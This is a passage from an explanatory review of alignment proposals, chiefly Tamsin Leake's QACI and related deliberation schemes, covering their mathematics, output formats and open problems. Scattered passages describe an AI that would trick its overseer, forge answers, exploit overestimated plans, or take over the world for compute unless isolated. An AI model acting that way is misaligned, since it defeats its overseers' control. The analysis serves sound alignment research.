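leogao listed three problems that remained unsolved. One was whether an AI could get anything useful out of HRH before it finished, ideally with some guarantee that the intermediate results would converge. Suppose that round *n* never changed the score of any world by more than 1/2ⁿ. After ten rounds, all later changes together could add up to at most 1/1,024, so the AI could safely use the tenth draft. Nothing about human reflection suggests such a limit. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to look far enough ahead to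 find practices that seem harmless now but that people will one day regard as crimes, and a discovery like that in round 500 could overturn the previous 499.

Another problem was how to build anything remotely like HRH. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for a first advanced AI, partly because "It involves recursion", and suggests that people could agree to do it with their second.

The last problem was contact with the real world. If HRH uses only information recorded at the beginning, the same inputs always give the same result. If Hugh can commission a survey in round 20, the result also depends on what people say that day, which may depend on the AI's actions in the meantime. Yudkowsky had run into a related difficulty with CEV, which predicts what people will come to value, although its own output would be one of the main influences on that future. He was still looking for an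 order of calculation that avoided an infinite regress.

A commenter argued that the first problem was worse than leogao thought. Reflection probably never ends, so even a superintelligence would only have estimates of its result. An AI that maximizes an estimate tends to pick the option it most overestimates. For example, if it correctly rates 999 plans at 5 but rates a strange plan worth −50 at 9, it will choose the strange plan. The commenter concluded that a utility maximizer is necessarily misaligned until the reflection has finished, and that an AI should optimize only mildly before then.

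One mild method is to pick at random from the 100 highest-rated plans. The AI would then choose the strange plan only 1% of the time, and the average result would be 4.45. The commenter acknowledged that mild optimization is still poorly understood as a decision theory. Yudkowsky had already leaned toward similar restraint in 2004. He guessed that people would want CEV to settle for "emergency first aid", and he wanted the AI to leave people's options open where their wishes were too hard to predict.

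leogao agreed that mild optimization would be the right choice in practice, but preferred another solution for what leogao called purely aesthetic reasons. The AI would be a maximizer that cares about a latent variable, a quantity it can't observe directly and has to infer. An oven's temperature is a latent variable for someone who can see only the thermometer, and a cook who cares about the temperature gains nothing by holding a match to the thermometer. Here the latent variable would be whatever the reflection converges to. The AI would estimate it with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

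This would help if the AI were properly uncertain, because it would notice that it knew little about the strange plan and would lower its rating. If the AI were confidently wrong about the plan, caring about the true value wouldn't help, because it would believe that the plan had the highest true value. The reply also assumes that the reflection converges, and leogao didn't know how to keep it from oscillating forever.

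## QACI, a day of thought that can request another

HRH never finishes, because every round has to return a process for the next one. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which she also proposed in 2022, gives the deliberator a phrase that ends the process. It also defines the deliberator, H, more specifically, as a real person who spends one real day at a computer. The AI's goal depends on what H would have written that day if one file had been different.

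### A day at the computer

A simple program first fills a large file with random data and sends it to H's computer. Leake calls this file the question. H opens it, thinks for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing until the answer arrives.

The real exchange marks a place in the world where the file's contents could have been different. H can't learn anything from the random data, and the real answer doesn't have to be useful. The AI's goal refers to the answer H would have sent if the same file had contained a meaningful question, such as "What should the utility function be?" Each such hypothetical exchange is called a query.

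In a later version, the file is one gigabyte and the program makes it partly from webcam images. A reader objected that a single exchange about random data is far too little for the AI to learn a whole brain from. Leake replied that the file works more like a set of coordinates for the person the goal is about than like training data. It contains 8 billion random bits, so no other computer on Earth will contain the same file by accident. The AI can study the person in other ways, such as asking them questions or scanning their brain.

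The idea grew out of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), in which an AI searches its hypotheses about the world for the agent that launched it, checks that this agent is the intended human, and works out and maximizes that agent's utility function. Leake found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind, or even the user rather than a nearby fly. She therefore looked for a way to reach the user through a file, which would be easier to identify.

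The AI can't influence H's day, which is over before the AI starts. The developers write the first question in advance and H writes all the others, so the AI doesn't choose any of them. Leake points out in her dialogue about QACI that an AI that chose the questions would ask whatever would trick H into making the AI's job easy.

Using H as they were on one particular day also fixes H's values as of that day, which seems to conflict with the hope that people's values will keep improving. Leake answers that a reasonable H would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and choosing their own values, rather than one in which everyone watches the most popular TV show of 2023 forever, so only H's commitment to letting people choose would be fixed. The answer is sensible, but it depends on having chosen a reasonable H.

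H also has to understand the plan beforehand. On the real day the file is gibberish, so a copy of H who opens it and finds an English sentence can tell they are in a query. Christiano tried to avoid this realization in his 2021 design, but Leake accepts it. The researcher in her dialogue argues that some people understand such situations well enough to keep helping the world outside after learning that they are hypothetical, and claims to be one of them.

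### 365,000 days in a row

In the 2022 version, the first query is "what's a utility function that represents human values?" H works on it for a day and sends back a file. The next copy of H receives that file, word for word, as its question. The chain continues until a copy sends a file that opens with "okay AI, i'm done. the answer is:" followed by formal mathematics.

In the notation used earlier, the phrase stands for FINAL and any file without it is a CALL, so H doesn't have to do anything special to request another day. If H falls ill at noon and sends a half-finished page, the next copy starts from that page. The AI has to predict what H would write, check for the phrase, and read the mathematics after it, but it doesn't have to interpret English instructions.

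A thousand years of thought takes about 365,000 one-day queries. Each copy first has to read what the earlier ones left, and if that takes a fifth of each day, reading uses up 200 of the 1,000 years. In Leake's dialogue, H works for about a week at a time, so the same 1,000 years would take about 52,000 queries. If each copy still needs a fifth of a day to catch up, reading uses up only about 29 years.

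One commenter doubted that H could solve such a hard problem while regularly losing their memory and fitting every insight into a gigabyte of notes. Another replied that a gigabyte of text is a lot. It is about a billion characters, which is plenty of storage but far too much to read. Reading 250 words a minute for ten hours covers perhaps 900,000 characters, less than a thousandth of the file.

Leake's solution is to put software in the file. The file can begin with a script that builds a large program on H's computer, and each copy can improve the program before passing it on. A new copy who opens the file might see a one-page summary, a searchable archive, and tests that check the previous day's work. If this cut the reading from a fifth of the day to a twentieth, 950 of the 1,000 years would remain. But each copy would rely on a program they couldn't inspect in a day, and a search tool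 that silently skipped some of the archive could mislead thousands of copies in a row.

Software also can't give a copy months of practice, which the ten-level tree lacked too, so the 365,000th copy is no more experienced than the first. A longer interval helps more than a longer chain. One commenter thought the plan would be more likely to work if the whole AI alignment community answered the questions and had six months for each, although this would make some of its other problems worse. Reaching 1,000 years would then take only 2,000 queries.

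The same commenter asked what would happen to the copies once their day was over. Leake answered that the AI could save them, or recreate them later, because the process is deterministic. She said that if she were H, she would probably accept the copies' deaths in return for a better chance of saving the world. The AI might not create detailed copies, since rough guesses about what H would write may be good enough.

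### Many copies at once

A chain is the simplest arrangement. H could also ask for fifty chains that each consider a problem from a different starting point, followed by one more that reads all fifty results. Leake describes such plans as directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams of queries connected by arrows that never form a loop.

The copy who requests the fifty chains never sees the results, because that copy's day has ended. A new copy reads them and has to rely on the instructions that came with them. The plan combines the two kinds of call described earlier. The chains report back, as they would in HCH, but to a successor who didn't think of the questions.

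That successor would have only 12 minutes per result in a ten-hour day. H could add a layer in between, with ten copies who each read five results and write a summary, and one copy who reads the ten summaries. Each result would then get two hours of attention, and each summary an hour. A graph also helps if a copy has an accident and never answers, because later copies can notice the gap and work with the other results.

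Leake suggested several other extensions in 2022. H could spend many such days at the computer, and queries would draw from them at random to get a wider range of views of H. Different people could have their own days and work on the problem together. Copies could talk to each other by video. H could also have a "supercalculator" that runs enormous programs. On the real day, the commands for these features would do nothing, but in a query the AI would consider what H would write if they worked.

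### Finding the question and replacing it

In 2023, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, defined "what H would have sent" mathematically. The definition searches whole universes for H's computer, whereas Christiano started in 2012 from a model of H's brain. Christiano had warned in 2011 that a search for a person might return a simulation of all of physics. QACI uses such a simulation on purpose and adds a way to change the person's circumstances.

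The definition uses six pieces of information.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | The real question, a file of random data |
| μ₁ | Data recorded before the question exists |
| μ₂ | Data recorded after the question exists but before the AI starts |
| α | A hypothesis about how the universe starts and what laws it follows |
| γ_q | A way to find the question in that universe and replace it |
| ξ | Background information that helps to find files, such as how a particular laptop stores data |

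To see how γ_q works, suppose the universe is the row of digits 0110 1011 0001 and the question is the middle block, 1011. A program *f* splits the row into the question and its surroundings, and a program *g* puts them back together. If *g* receives 0000 instead of 1011, it returns 0110 0000 0001, and *f* must then split this new row into 0000 and the same surroundings as before. The two programs must pass this test for every block of four digits. A program that prints 1011 without reading the universe fails, because it would still print 1011 after the replacement.

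In the real definition, the row is the state of an entire universe and the block is H's file. Many pairs of programs could pass the test, so each pair gets a weight. A pair gets more weight if its programs are simpler or run faster, or if the changed world shares more of its past with the original. A pair that takes twice as long to run as an otherwise equal pair gets half the weight. A pair that replaced the file but also gave H different parents would get very little weight.

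The shared information ξ keeps the definition from counting the same complexity several times. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe how the laptop stores data and another thousand to describe where one file is. Four separate descriptions, for μ₁, μ₂, the question and the answer, would take 4,004,000 bits. Sharing the million bits reduces the total to 1,004,000.

The recorded data μ₁ and μ₂ help identify our universe and establish when H's day happened. They might include Wikipedia, other large parts of the internet, the AI's code, a language model, and an explanation of the plan. An earlier attempt at the mathematics, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, used a definition that could pick out people answering questions anywhere in the world, including in the future, where a hostile intelligence might imitate them. The 2023 version requires the question to come after μ₁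 and before μ₂, which puts H's day before the AI starts.

A commenter asked how Leake dealt with counterfactuals being underdefined. Real webcam noise would essentially never spell out an English sentence, so it isn't obvious what the rest of the world should be like if it had. Leake replied that her counterfactuals might be wrong but wouldn't be underdefined, because the mathematics always gives some result. The commenter was more worried that the mathematics would be bad, and suggested that the AI should stay uncertain about which definition of counterfactuals is right and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought an accurate definition would be enough. Her reply addresses the worry about underdefinition, but a precise definition could still describe a world in which H behaves strangely.

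### Finding a signed answer

The definition replaces the random file with the new question, *q′*, and must then identify H's answer in the future of the changed world. But that future contains an enormous number of files, and nothing so far distinguishes an answer from any other data. A short or repetitive answer could turn up almost anywhere.

For this reason every answer carries a signature. If π is what H writes, the signed answer is

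Sign(π, *q′*) = Hash(π ∥ *q′*) ∥ π,

where ∥ joins two pieces of data and Hash turns any data into a scrambled string of fixed length. One reader of the formalization couldn't see why it involved cryptography at all. The reason is that a signed answer is very unlikely to exist unless someone deliberately produced it in reply to that particular question. If H writes "yes" in reply to a different question, the signature is different.

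Leake and Persson make the signature 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. A signed answer must be as long as the original question, so if the question is one gigabyte, H has about 732 megabytes left to write in.

The hash also has to be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI or for the programs that search for files. Otherwise a search program could make up a signed answer that nobody had written. Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. This is a demanding requirement because the hash has to withstand any trick that a superintelligent AI might discover.

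For each way of finding the answer, the definition counts only the matching moments closest to the question in time. This is meant to favor the file H sends that evening over forgeries that a later AI might scatter across the universe. The result is a set of possible answers with weights that can add up to less than 1, since the search may not always find an answer.

### An answer that defines the next call

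A function called EvalMath then reads the answer as mathematics. It takes a text and the kind of object the text should describe. If the text is a valid description, it returns the object, and otherwise it returns nothing. When the object should be a number, "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing.

The required object here is a function *f* (unrelated to the search program above) that takes all six items in the table and returns *u*, a score between 0 and 1 for each action the AI could take:

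*f*(*q*, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ_q, ξ) = *u*.

Leake and Persson use scores for actions because they saw no advantage in a utility function over worlds. An H who has finished can write an *f* that ignores the six items and always returns the same *u*. An H who wants another day can use the items to call QACI again:

*f*(*q*, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ_q, ξ) = Read(QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, *notes*))(*q*, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ_q, ξ).

Suppose the notes contain the day's draft and a list of doubts about it. In the universe α, the method γ_q replaces the random file with the notes. QACI finds what H writes after reading them. Read picks the highest-weighted answer that is valid mathematics of the right kind. That answer is a function, and it receives the same six items. The second copy can therefore make a call of the same sort, and so can the third.

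H doesn't know the complete laws of physics, or which of the many hypothetical universes they are in. They don't need to, because α and the other symbols are placeholders that the definition fills in afterwards. The agreed phrase is no longer necessary, because every answer is an expression, and the process continues if the expression contains another call.

If H instead repeated the whole definition in each answer, including the search for the question, errors would compound. Suppose the correct location of the question has 90% of the weight. If ten calls each search again, the chance that all ten use the correct location is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The definition passes the location along, so the chance stays at 90% however many calls there are.

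H can also write rules for what happens next. For example, H could send a draft to ten copies, use it if at least eight approve, and otherwise send the objections to a new copy, who writes a better draft and applies the same rule. If the first draft passes, the process needs 11 copies, including the original H. If 999 drafts fail before one passes, it needs 11,000. The definition doesn't fix the number of calls or how they are connected, because both depend on what the copies write.

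Under such a rule, H still has some control after their day is over. Instead of trusting the next copy to decide, as in an ordinary hand-over, H has already decided that eight approvals are enough, and the mathematics applies that decision to answers H will never read. But if all ten copies approve the draft because they share a blind spot, the rule can't detect this, whereas an H who was still there might have become suspicious.

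An expression can also include calculations that no real computer could finish. If H wants to know whether a conjecture is true, H can write an expression that sends the next copy a file beginning "It's true" if it is and "It's false" if it isn't. The AI may not know which file the copy receives, but the expression has a definite meaning, and that copy starts the day knowing the answer. Such expressions replace the supercalculator of 2022 and give H much of what the unlimited computer provided in Christiano's proposal.

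Such power can be dangerous because an enormous calculation might contain a hostile AI. Leake has written that H has to be careful about what to run, and that the copies could avoid calculations that need a lot of compute or wait until they have proofs that they are safe to run. The language H writes in must also be able to describe QACI itself, which one commenter thought impossible because of Tarski's theorem about truth.

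### When an answer fails

Some answers won't be valid mathematics, since H might, for example, leave out a bracket. Suppose that in one hypothetical universe, answers with 60% of the weight give the scoring function A, answers with 10% give B, and answers with 30% don't evaluate to anything. The definition discards the failures and divides the other weights by their total, 0.7. This step, called normalization, gives A a weight of 6/7 and B a weight of 1/7.

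If A gives an action 0.9 and B gives it 0.2, the combined score is 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.8. Without normalization it would be 0.56. Normalization raises every action's score by the same factor within this one universe, so it doesn't affect what the AI should do there, but it matters when the definition combines several universes.

Suppose a second universe is just as plausible, but H's answers there are harder to find and have a total weight of only 0.07. Normalization makes H's views in the two universes count equally, when otherwise those in the first would count ten times as much. Leake and Persson wanted this because once the definition has found the question, it should use the answer however hard the answer is to find. They didn't normalize the search for the question, so universes in which the question is hard to find still count for less.

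Discarding failures means that a rare, strange answer can decide everything in a universe. This would happen if 99.9% of the answers there failed because of the same small mistake, and the remaining 0.1% came from a copy of H who had a very strange day. If no answer evaluates, the universe drops out.

Normalization applies only to the final scores. For intermediate calls, H has to write a rule like Read. Suppose half the weight is on garbled text, 30% on draft C and 20% on draft D. Normalization would keep both drafts, with weights of 3/5 and 2/5, but Read continues with C alone. H could instead write a rule that also tries D. Leake and Persson have QACI return all the candidates with their weights so that the caller can decide what to ignore.

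### Averaging before choosing

The AI will never know exactly which universe it is in or what H is like. One commenter summarized QACI as a procedure that finds the best available model of H, gets a utility function from that model, and then looks for the action that scores highest under that function. Leake replied that this settles on a single model too early, and that the AI should average over all its models of H before choosing an action.

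Suppose the AI can release a gene-edited mosquito everywhere or test it on one island first, and has three models of H.

| Model of H | Probability | Score for releasing everywhere | Score for testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 35% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.8 |

If the AI begins by picking the likeliest model, it releases the mosquito everywhere, even though it thinks there is a 60% chance that H would rate this as badly as possible. If it averages first, releasing the mosquito everywhere scores 0.40 and testing it scores 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.84, so it runs the test. In symbols, the AI should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

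Σ *P*(*M*) × *U*(*M*, *a*),

where *P*(*M*) is the probability of a model and *U*(*M*, *a*) is the score that H would give the action according to that model.

This is why Leake wants H to return a function rather than just a favorite action. If each model of H returned only a favorite, the AI would learn that model 1 ranks the release first, but not that it rates the test almost as highly.

An average also depends on how each H uses the scale. An H who gives bad actions 0 and good ones 1 has five times the influence of one who gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Leake's dialogue suggests giving extreme scores less weight, or giving every scoring function a limited budget of votes. The formalization leaves open whether to use a simple average or a bargaining method called Rose, which should make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. A hostile hypothesis would also get a share of the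 average, so the commenter preferred to pick one hypothesis at random and follow it.

In the 2023 version, the AI makes this choice only once. It returns a single action, such as a command for a Linux computer to run, and then stops. Leake expects that the action would almost certainly build and launch a better AI.

### The project since 2023

In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a nonprofit of that name in 2023, with QACI as its main research agenda, and expected significant progress within "months to years". One supporter thought the nonprofit had a fairly low chance of making a difference, but found its ideas unusual enough to justify donating $15,000.

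The project stayed small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) named Leake and Persson as the people working on QACI and listed $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, compared with $1.7 million for ARC's theoretical work. It listed one publication for the year and no critiques. A reader had pointed out that an earlier critique seemed to have disappeared from the web.

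Leake's *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* mostly concerns how an AI should choose its initial hypotheses about a person so that hostile ones don't dominate. It proposes describing the person by their beliefs rather than by a program that behaves like them. Leake called much of the mathematics a sketch.

The post also describes a chatbot with a loop much like QACI's. Every second, the chatbot outputs what it predicts its user would add to the conversation after long reflection. During this reflection, a copy of the user writes until they produce "END OF ITERATION." The next copy starts from that text, and the process stops when one of them writes "END OF LOOP." Each copy can decide how long to work, whereas in the 2022 version everyone has a day.

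After the formalization, Leake said she might soon publish "QACI 2", which would simplify the search by identifying H as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer. The random file would then be unnecessary. By April 2026, no such post had appeared on her LessWrong page, under the username carado, where the newest post was still the one on epistemic states. It may exist elsewhere, because Leake has removed some of her posts from public lists out of concern that people are careless with hazardous ideas. In March 2026, her profile still described her as Orthogonal's head of research. The 2023 formalization remains the most complete version of QACI she has made public.

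## What the deliberators must hand back

In the 2023 version of QACI, H's work must end in a mathematical function that scores actions. Other proposals require other kinds of answer from H. The kind of answer determines how much H must know before stopping, and how much the AI or a later person has to work out.

Suppose the question is what an AI should do about a harbor town that keeps flooding. H could work out how everything will go and submit a single number, such as 0.73. H could write a function that rates every possible future of the town, or one that rates each action the AI could take today, such as 0.9 for starting a sea wall and 0.4 for buying out the houses. H could also write an instruction, such as "Build the wall, but leave the marsh open to the tide." Finally, H could name a successor, perhaps H after spending tomorrow with the fishermen, or submit a program in which twelve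 residents deliberate for a month.

| What H returns | Where | What H must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Christiano's 2012 proposal | How the world will go, including what the AI does | H can't find our world among the simulated ones, or misjudges the AI |
| A utility function over worlds | HRH, QACI in 2022 | What makes any possible world good | A world H never thought of gets a high score |
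| A score for each action | Christiano's later version, QACI in 2023 | What each action would lead to | H misjudges the consequences |
| A plain-language answer | HCH | The subject of the question | The reader takes it the wrong way |
| The name of a successor | The ELK chain | What happened to each candidate in one day | The successor has changed in a way H can't see |
| A program for the next round | CEV, HRH | Which procedure would reason better | A bad procedure keeps itself in place |

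With a function over worlds, the AI makes the predictions, but the function has to cover worlds that nobody had in mind. If H's function counts only dry houses, a future in which the AI has moved everyone up a hill and filled in the harbor gets the highest score.

Deliberators can easily write a goal in plain language, but such a goal is hard to maximize. A builder who reads "leave the marsh open to the tide" knows that a gap of one centimeter won't do, but an AI comparing a million designs needs a rule for how much each gap is worth. In HCH, most answers go to another copy of Hugh, who will usually understand what was meant. The danger of misunderstanding is at the top of the tree, where the reader may be a machine. QACI lets copies write to each other in English but requires the final result to be mathematical.

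Naming a successor requires the least knowledge. H only has to judge who had a good day, and doesn't need a view about sea walls. But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example of what H could miss. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing that happened on the day they watched it would have warned H against choosing them.

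### Telling a final answer from a request

If H may return either a result or another question, the definition needs a way to tell them apart. The 2022 version of QACI checks for an agreed phrase at the start of the file. Leake's dialogue uses a similar phrase, "okay, i'm done for sure:". A random file would start with this 24-character phrase less than once in 10⁵⁷ tries, so random data is no threat to the scheme.

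People are more likely to cause an accidental match. Suppose a copy wants to warn the next one and starts the file with "okay, i'm done for sure: these words end the process, so don't use them yet." The process ends, and the AI tries to read the warning as mathematics. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If H has finished but types "Okay" with a capital letter, the file goes to another copy, who can correct it with the loss of a day.

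With a typed reply, H chooses FINAL or CALL from a menu, and the label is sent separately from the text, so nothing H writes in the notes can end the process by accident. H can still choose the wrong label. The designers also have to decide how to treat a missing or damaged label. CALL is the safer default because another copy of H can then look at the file.

The 2023 version has no label. H always sends a formula, which may contain another call, and the definition uses that formula's value, much as a spreadsheet evaluates a cell whether it contains 7 or a reference to another cell.

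This reverses what happens when H does nothing special. In 2022, half a page of notes was enough for the next copy to continue from. In 2023, the same notes are almost certainly not a valid formula, so the definition discards them. H can guard against this by starting each morning with a ready-made call that has an empty space for notes, and filling the space during the day. H could still end the process by accident. While learning the language, H might write a test formula that gives every action 0.5. This is a valid scoring function, so if H sends it by mistake, it becomes the result, and the AI has no reason to prefer one action over another.

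An answer can also make sense to a person and still fail to evaluate. Suppose H gives the sea wall a score of 1.2 to emphasize how good it is. Scores must be between 0 and 1, so EvalMath, which evaluates the answers, returns nothing, and the definition handles the answer the same way it handles gibberish, even if H worked on it carefully for years. For calls before the last one, H can write a rule that sends a broken answer to a new copy for repair. For the last call, the only protection is to check the formula before sending it, which software on H's computer could do.

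Size also limits what H can hand back. With a one-gigabyte question file, Leake and Persson's format leaves H about 732 megabytes to write in. If the AI's action is a command of just 30 bits, less than four letters, there are about 1.07 billion possible commands. A table with a one-byte score for each would take 1.07 gigabytes and wouldn't fit, so H has to send a rule for calculating the scores instead.

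### Whether a utility function loses anything

HRH returns a utility function in every round. A commenter objected that people might, on reflection, come up with a better kind of output, so a process meant to capture the best that people could do shouldn't assume this one. In the 2012 thread under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a participant had already argued against forcing a "real-valued utility function" on the deliberators, since it wasn't clear which "worlds" an AI should optimize. But the same participant thought that the developers had to understand from the start how the AI would use the output, because they couldn't stop it later. The form of the answer is therefore one of the few things the developers can't leave to H.

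In a separate exchange about QACI, a commenter asked Leake what would happen if there were no function that the AI ought to maximize, or only one too big for the file. Leake answered that if some actions are preferable to others, a utility function is a "fully lossless" way for H to express which ones the AI should take. If maximizing a utility function over worlds turns out to be a mistake, H can give the highest score to actions that lead to something else, such as a superintelligent assistant that accepts correction and helps people find a better scheme.

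Even if the deliberators must answer in a fixed format, they can still reach a goal the format doesn't list, as long as one of the permitted answers is a request for further deliberation.

The reply assumes that a description of the assistant fits in the file H hands back. The commenter had imagined a file of an exabyte, over a billion times what H has in the 2023 version. Leake argued that if an exabyte is enough to describe a communication channel between a person and an AI on Earth, it is enough to set up an assistant that asks people what they want. Asking probably has a short description, but "accepts correction" is harder. H would have to define it mathematically, and nobody knows how long that definition would be. H could avoid writing the definition by scoring each action according to whether later copies approve of the assistant that action would build. The file would then need to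 contain only the procedure for consulting the copies, but they would have to be able to recognize a good assistant.

Leake's argument requires only that one good scoring function be short enough for H to send. "Lossless" can't mean that H could send any scoring function, because most are too long. If actions are 34 bits long, even a yes or no for each possible action takes more than two gigabytes.

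It also assumes that H's preferences are complete, meaning that H can compare any two actions, and transitive, meaning that if H prefers A to B and B to C, H also prefers A to C. Scores can represent any such ranking of a finite list of actions. H can give the worst action 0, the best 1, and the others scores in between. A finite list also guarantees that some action has the highest score. If there were infinitely many policies scoring 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, there would always be a better one, which was another of the commenter's worries.

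People's preferences aren't always complete. Suppose H can't decide whether saving the marsh is better than building a school, but doesn't consider them equally good. Adding a teacher makes the school better, but H still can't compare it with the marsh. Scores can't represent these preferences. If the marsh had the same score as both versions of the school, the two versions would have the same score as each other, although H prefers the one with the extra teacher.

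This may not matter much for choosing a single action. H can give a score of 1 to saving the marsh and to the school with the extra teacher, and 0 to the plain school. The AI will then take one of the two actions that H has no reason to reject. If H's preferences are circular, so that each of three plans loses to another, H can give the highest score to a fourth plan, asking people.

The loss appears when the AI is unsure what H would write. It then averages the possible scores, so the size of the gaps between them matters as well as their order. Suppose there is a 60% chance that H prefers the marsh and would score it 0.6 and the school 0.5, and a 40% chance that H prefers the school and would score the marsh 0.1 and the school 0.9. The school wins, averaging 0.66 to the marsh's 0.40. If the H who prefers the marsh had instead scored it 1 and the school 0, the marsh would win by 0.64 to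 0.36. An H with no view about how much better one option is must still write down a gap, and the AI will act on it as though H meant it.

So the reply is convincing if H would be content with at least one available action and can describe it well enough for a formula to pick it out. The assistant is the obvious candidate. But if H could define an assistant that reliably accepts correction, perhaps the people outside could too, and they would then need QACI much less. Leake argues for going through H because H has far more time to work on the definition.

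### Why QACI scores actions

To choose an action with a utility function U(*w*) over worlds, an AI has to calculate

E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)],

the average value of the worlds that might follow if it took action *a*. Someone has to decide what counts as a possible world, how likely each one is, and what "if it took action *a*" means when the AI is itself part of the world. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano wanted to leave those decisions to the deliberator by asking for a score U′(*a*) for each action. He thought this might even be easier to define. Worlds are enormous, and people might have to become very different before they could judge one, but "actions are close to home."

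In return, the deliberator has to understand what each action would lead to. Christiano didn't consider this a big problem, because the deliberator only needs to be as wise as the AI. Suppose the sea wall would happen to save a rare snail. If the AI can't anticipate that H would give it credit for the snail, the credit can't influence what the AI does.

Scores over actions can also express more than a utility function over worlds. Say two patients with equal claims need the same kidney, and H thinks the AI should toss a coin. If the world is worth 0.8 whichever patient gets the kidney, the coin toss also has an expected value of 0.8, so a function over those worlds can't favor it. A function over actions can give 0.9 to the coin toss and 0.8 to simply choosing a patient. H could fix the first function by making the value of a world depend on how the AI made the decision, but scores over actions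 don't need this change. H can still use a utility function over worlds by writing a formula that scores each action by the expected value above.

Leake and Persson had a simpler reason for leaving out a "proper utility function" for now. They thought it would only constrain the AI's choice of actions, and saw no sign that it would make H's answers easier to predict or help in any other way. They did think it might help if a hostile intelligence ran simulations of the AI to mislead it about where it is. An AI that cared about worlds might give those cases less weight because it could influence little of the future from inside them. They weren't sure how to arrange this, or whether it would help much.

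Scoring actions also simplifies the AI's goal. In Leake's dialogue, the mathematics describes our world only to find H. The scoring program takes no input from the AI, so nothing the AI does can change the true scores. The AI's only goal is to choose an action that scores well. But it doesn't care about the world around it, and the researcher in the dialogue says it would take over the world for more computing power if it could. Its developers must therefore isolate it completely, except for the one action it returns.

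A commenter under the dialogue thought such constraints probably meant the AI would have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful. The commenter preferred a system that people could start at a low level of ability and make more capable only as needed.

Christiano's point that actions are familiar is also weaker here. It fits an AI deciding whether to order more cement, but QACI's one action is probably a command that launches a more powerful AI. Judging that command means judging much of the future, which is no smaller a task than judging worlds, though H would have a great deal of time and mathematics to do it with.

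### Asking about one policy or action at a time

The commenter who questioned Leake about utility functions also asked why H should write a function at all, and suggested three more direct questions to put to H. The first is "How good is policy π?", where a policy is a rule for what the AI does in every situation. The AI looks for the policy that gets the best answer, so H only has to evaluate one policy and doesn't need a formula that covers all of them. But a different copy of H evaluates each policy, without seeing the others. If a generous copy gives a mediocre policy 0.9 and a strict copy gives an excellent policy 0.8, the AI picks the mediocre one. The policy also has to fit in the question file, and a neural network with 100 billion two-byte parameters takes up 200 gigabytes.

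Another option is to ask H "What is the best action in context *c*?" whenever the AI has to act, and have the AI do what H answers. The context is the AI's situation, including what it has observed. H doesn't have to think about policies or scores, and the commenter considered this the most "human-like" approach because nothing searches for a maximum. Leake had listed something similar in 2022, a new chain of queries for each decision. With this approach, the AI can't find actions that H wouldn't think of. It also learns only H's favorite, with no scores for the alternatives. And the copies of H may not cooperate. One might start the sea wall at the east end on Monday, and another might start at the west end on Tuesday because the context didn't include the first copy's reasons.

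The last suggestion is to ask "How good is action *y* in context *c*?" and take the action with the highest score. The AI can then use its own ingenuity to find actions, so H no longer has to come up with them. But H has to evaluate each step separately, and the first step of a good plan can look bad. A copy who sees only "demolish the old pier" may give it 0.2 without realizing that the new wall will stand there.

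For versions that act repeatedly, the commenter preferred that the AI pick one hypothesis about the world at random at the start and keep it. If 5% of the hypotheses lead to hostile answers, this gives a 95% chance of avoiding them. An AI that picked again for each of 100 decisions would have only a 0.6% chance of avoiding them every time.

Asking H to rate policies or actions has a more serious drawback. The AI's candidate becomes part of the question, so searching for the highest rating also selects for text that misleads H. A plan might get a perfect score because its description contains a persuasive but false argument. Asking H for the best action is less vulnerable to this, since the AI doesn't write the context directly, but its earlier actions can still influence that context. QACI avoids this problem at the start by giving H a fixed question that asks for a scoring function.

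H can still choose any of these approaches from inside QACI. For instance, H could write a formula that asks ten new copies to rate each action and uses the lowest rating, so that a misleading description would have to fool all ten. H could also use the step-by-step approach by giving the highest score to a command that starts a system that consults H in every new context. The AI would then have to predict both the formula H would write and the answers of the copies the formula calls.

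## Endless deferral and circular definitions

A formula that depends on later copies of H has a value only if those copies eventually supply one, and they might not. Each morning, a careful H could reason that another day might improve the draft and would do no harm. The argument is as true on day 365,000 as on day one. All the copies have the same character, so if one finds it convincing, the rest probably will too.

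### Three deliberators

Suppose H only has to choose between 0 (leaving the harbor alone) and 1 (building the sea wall). Here are three ways H might behave.

- The passer hands the same question over to another copy, every time.
- The contrarian asks another copy the same question, waits for the reply and returns the opposite.
- The counter receives a number along with the question. If the number is above zero, H lowers it by one and hands over. At zero, H replies FINAL 1.

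Someone could treat each of these as a program and follow the calls until an answer comes back. They could treat it as an equation and look for values that make both sides equal. Or they could treat it as a formula and work out its value from its parts, so a formula containing a call has no value until the call has one.

| Deliberator | Run as a program | Solved as an equation | Evaluated as a formula |
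|---|---|---|---|
| Passer | Never stops | 0 and 1 both work | No value |
| Contrarian | Never stops | Neither 0 nor 1 works, but a probability of 1/2 does | No value |
| Counter, starting from 3 | Returns 1 after four queries | 1 | 1 |

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the contrarian's equation, *x* = 1 − *x*. If answers may be random and *p* is the probability of a 1, the opposite answer is 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The equation then becomes *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/2.

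Running and evaluating give the same result in this table, but not always. One possible exception is "return 1 if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and otherwise 0." If the statement about even numbers is true, a program that checks them one by one never finishes, but the formula still has the value 1.

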